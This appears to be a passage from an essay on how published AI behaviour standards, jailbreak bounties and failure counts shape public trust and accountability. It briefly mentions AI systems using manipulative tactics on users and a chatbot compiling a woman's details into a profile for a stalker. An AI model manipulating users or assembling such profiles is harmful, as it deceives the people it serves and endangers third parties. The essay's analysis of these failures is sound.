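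General warnings do little to achieve this. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 2026), medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis with or without the standard warning that it "can make mistakes". *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports that the warning made no meaningful difference to how they diagnosed. The students already gave ChatGPT's advice less weight than people usually give to advice, so there may have been little trust left to reduce.

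A specific warning can have a much larger effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that told people which manipulative tactics an AI was using on them. People who saw these warnings rated the AI's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among those who did not, a large difference (0.84 standard deviations). Their intention to rely on its advice seemed to change less than their opinion of its character.

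Experience alone may not correct people's expectations either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed difficult questions with an AI model that argued for an answer. Some models were always right and others always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the unreliable model 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

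The researchers chose questions that most people find hard, so users might do better on familiar subjects. But a parent asking about a dose, or a client asking about a precedent, is often in the same position as the participants who got no feedback. Such people could learn from published failure reports what they cannot discover for themselves, provided the reports identify the kinds of question that AI systems answer wrongly.

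The evidence that failures affect trust is fairly good, but the evidence that people read meaning into omissions comes from a different setting. These experiments mostly measured trust, belief or willingness to use a service, so they provide little evidence about what people later demand of developers.

### When a published standard becomes a promise

Regulators and courts sometimes hold companies to what they publish. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has long treated privacy policies as promises. In 2014, Snapchat settled the commission's charges that it had misled users by saying their messages would disappear, when recipients had several ways to keep them.

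Statements of good intentions are harder to enforce. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard investors that the company had misled them by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it. The court considered such a code aspirational, so publishing it did not amount to saying that everyone complied.

A behaviour specification contains both kinds of statement. A rule that a chatbot will never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks resembles Snapchat's claim, because it is specific and a customer might rely on it. A commitment to "care" is more like the code of ethics. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, which would make it harder to argue that the whole document is a promise about current products. But a company would have a weaker defence if it advertised one of the rules to customers without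 such a caveat.

### Ambitious standards and vague ones

People who favour ambitious public standards argue that outsiders cannot hold a developer to account unless they can compare its conduct with a published text. Such a text may help users even though few of them will read it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws on computer security to argue that transparency can protect people who do not understand the technology. Specialists' scrutiny of clinical trials similarly benefits patients, most of whom could not assess a trial themselves.

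Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, shows how this can work. It ties the safeguards Anthropic must have to its models' capabilities. Because earlier versions are public, people can compare them with later ones and argue about the changes. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a charge that Anthropic quietly removed several commitments, including one to plan for pauses in development. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says the company did not hide a change it made in 2026.

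The critics did not get the commitment back, though. A public standard lets outsiders show that a developer has lowered it, but does not stop the developer from lowering it.

Opponents argue that ambitious standards promise perfection from systems that will always make some mistakes. McGregor and colleagues wrote what they call "intentionally lofty and unachievable" claims for OLMo, which suited a contest whose participants were trying to disprove them. The same claims would be dangerous in a product's documentation, because customers might believe them. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on an AI adviser from the start and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Telling people that the adviser never makes certain mistakes is unlikely to make them more cautious.

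Opponents also expect developers to protect themselves with vague wording, as Chan predicted for behaviour specifications, and there are some signs of this. Anthropic says it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, a phrase that covers both those it has met and those it has not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company's investor prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Legal liability gives a company some reason to write this way. The State of AI argued that describing the risks frankly would give Anthropic's opponents a document to use against it, although playing them down would have drawbacks too.

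Liability can also discourage vagueness, because investors can sue a company that fails to disclose an important risk. Anthropic cited competition, not liability, as its reason for weakening its scaling policy in 2026. According to Tech Trenches, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If competition is the main pressure, less ambitious standards would not remove it.

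The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a developer can set a standard as an aim without claiming that its model meets it. A developer could say that its chatbot should never invent a court case, and also publish how often the chatbot does so. Outsiders could then criticise the developer for missing its aim, giving a false error rate or failing to improve. Customers would know not to rely on the aim alone. However, developers would have to publish unflattering figures that their rivals might keep secret.

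### Jailbreaks, payouts and rising counts

People can misread a reporting programme even when its rules are clear. Three mistakes seem especially likely.

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties but pay for universal ones in private programmes. Readers who see that a developer's bounty excludes jailbreaks may therefore be wrong to conclude that the developer considers them harmless. An exclusion does show that the developer would rather spend its money on something else, and people may reasonably object to that choice.

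A payout shows that somebody demonstrated a particular failure on a particular day, though it can look like proof that a model is unsafe. The DEF CON judges paid out most of their prize pool, but the total depended on how many people took part, the claims in the documentation and how much the judges offered for each kind of report. A company with no bounty pays nothing, however dangerous its product. If a developer has fixed the failure that earned a payout, its product may be safer than one that nobody has examined.

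An unclaimed prize doesn't prove that a system is safe either. Suppose a working jailbreak exists, and each skilled entrant has an independent 2% chance of finding it. The chance that they all miss it is 67% with 20 entrants and about 2% with 200. Developers who announce that nobody has won should therefore say how many people seriously tried.

The third mistake is to assume that a rising count means AI is getting worse. The number of recorded failures is the product of four factors. The figures here are invented.

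| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 2 million |
| Failures per 100 users | 10 | 5 |
| Share of failures that people report | 1% | 3% |
| Share of reports that meet the definition | 40% | 60% |
| Failures on record | 400 | 1,800 |

The count is 4.5 times as high in the second year, although each user encounters half as many failures. It rises because there are more users, the reporting system is better and the definition is wider.

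Publicity can also raise the number of reports. After a since-debunked paper criticised the MMR vaccine, reports of side effects in the United States rose along with negative news coverage, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Claims of vaccine side effects in VAERS can offer insight into vaccine hesitancy*. The vaccine may not have caused some of the reported events. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Improving Public Understanding of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* quotes an official warning that reports may be "incomplete, inaccurate, coincidental, and unverified".

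A rise in reports can be a sign of trust. *Strengthening post-market COVID-19 vaccine safety surveillance and research*, based on interviews in Kenya, South Africa and Canada, found that people's willingness to report depended on whether they thought anyone would respond. The number of reports may therefore rise because a developer answers them promptly, or fall because it ignores them even as its product gets worse.

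A rising count may also mean that AI is causing more harm. Checking this would require applying the same definition to both years, dividing each count by the amount of AI use, and estimating how the share of failures that people report has changed. That share is the hardest to estimate because nobody has a list of unreported failures.

### Who should decide what counts as failure?

Deciding what counts as a failure involves a value judgement, even when the result looks technical. No expert can settle how many harmless questions a chatbot should refuse to prevent one injury in the way a doctor can say whether a dose is too high for a child. The answer depends on how much one values answering those questions and preventing the injury. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is precise, but legislators still had to choose the number.

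The judges at DEF CON often had to make such judgements. McGregor and colleagues give the example of certain depictions of religious figures, which are illegal or taboo in some cultures and celebrated in others. The judges could consult legal and other experts, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that the hackers' similar experience made the judges' task easier. A chatbot with users in a hundred countries would produce more varied disputes.

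Developers have a strong claim to help define reportable failures, since they know what their systems can do and what each rule would cost. They also benefit from narrow definitions, which is a good reason not to let them decide alone. Many participants in Li and colleagues' survey wanted users and the public to help draw attention to AI's risks and address them, alongside government and industry. That doesn't mean they want to write the definitions, but people expected to notice failures could reasonably ask for a say in what counts as one.

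Public opinion may reflect people's general feelings about technology, or their political party's position, more than the facts about a particular risk. The survey also suggests that people would overlook failures they cannot see. These are reasons to show people concrete cases and explain the consequences before asking for their views. Specialists could decide whether an answer was false or dangerous, while a wider group could decide which harms deserve priority and how many mistakes are tolerable.

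That group should include people who do not use the product. When a chatbot compiles a woman's employer, gym and street into a profile for a stalker, it does what its user intended. A definition of alignment that mentions only makers and users leaves out her interests, and a developer that consults only its customers may never hear from her.
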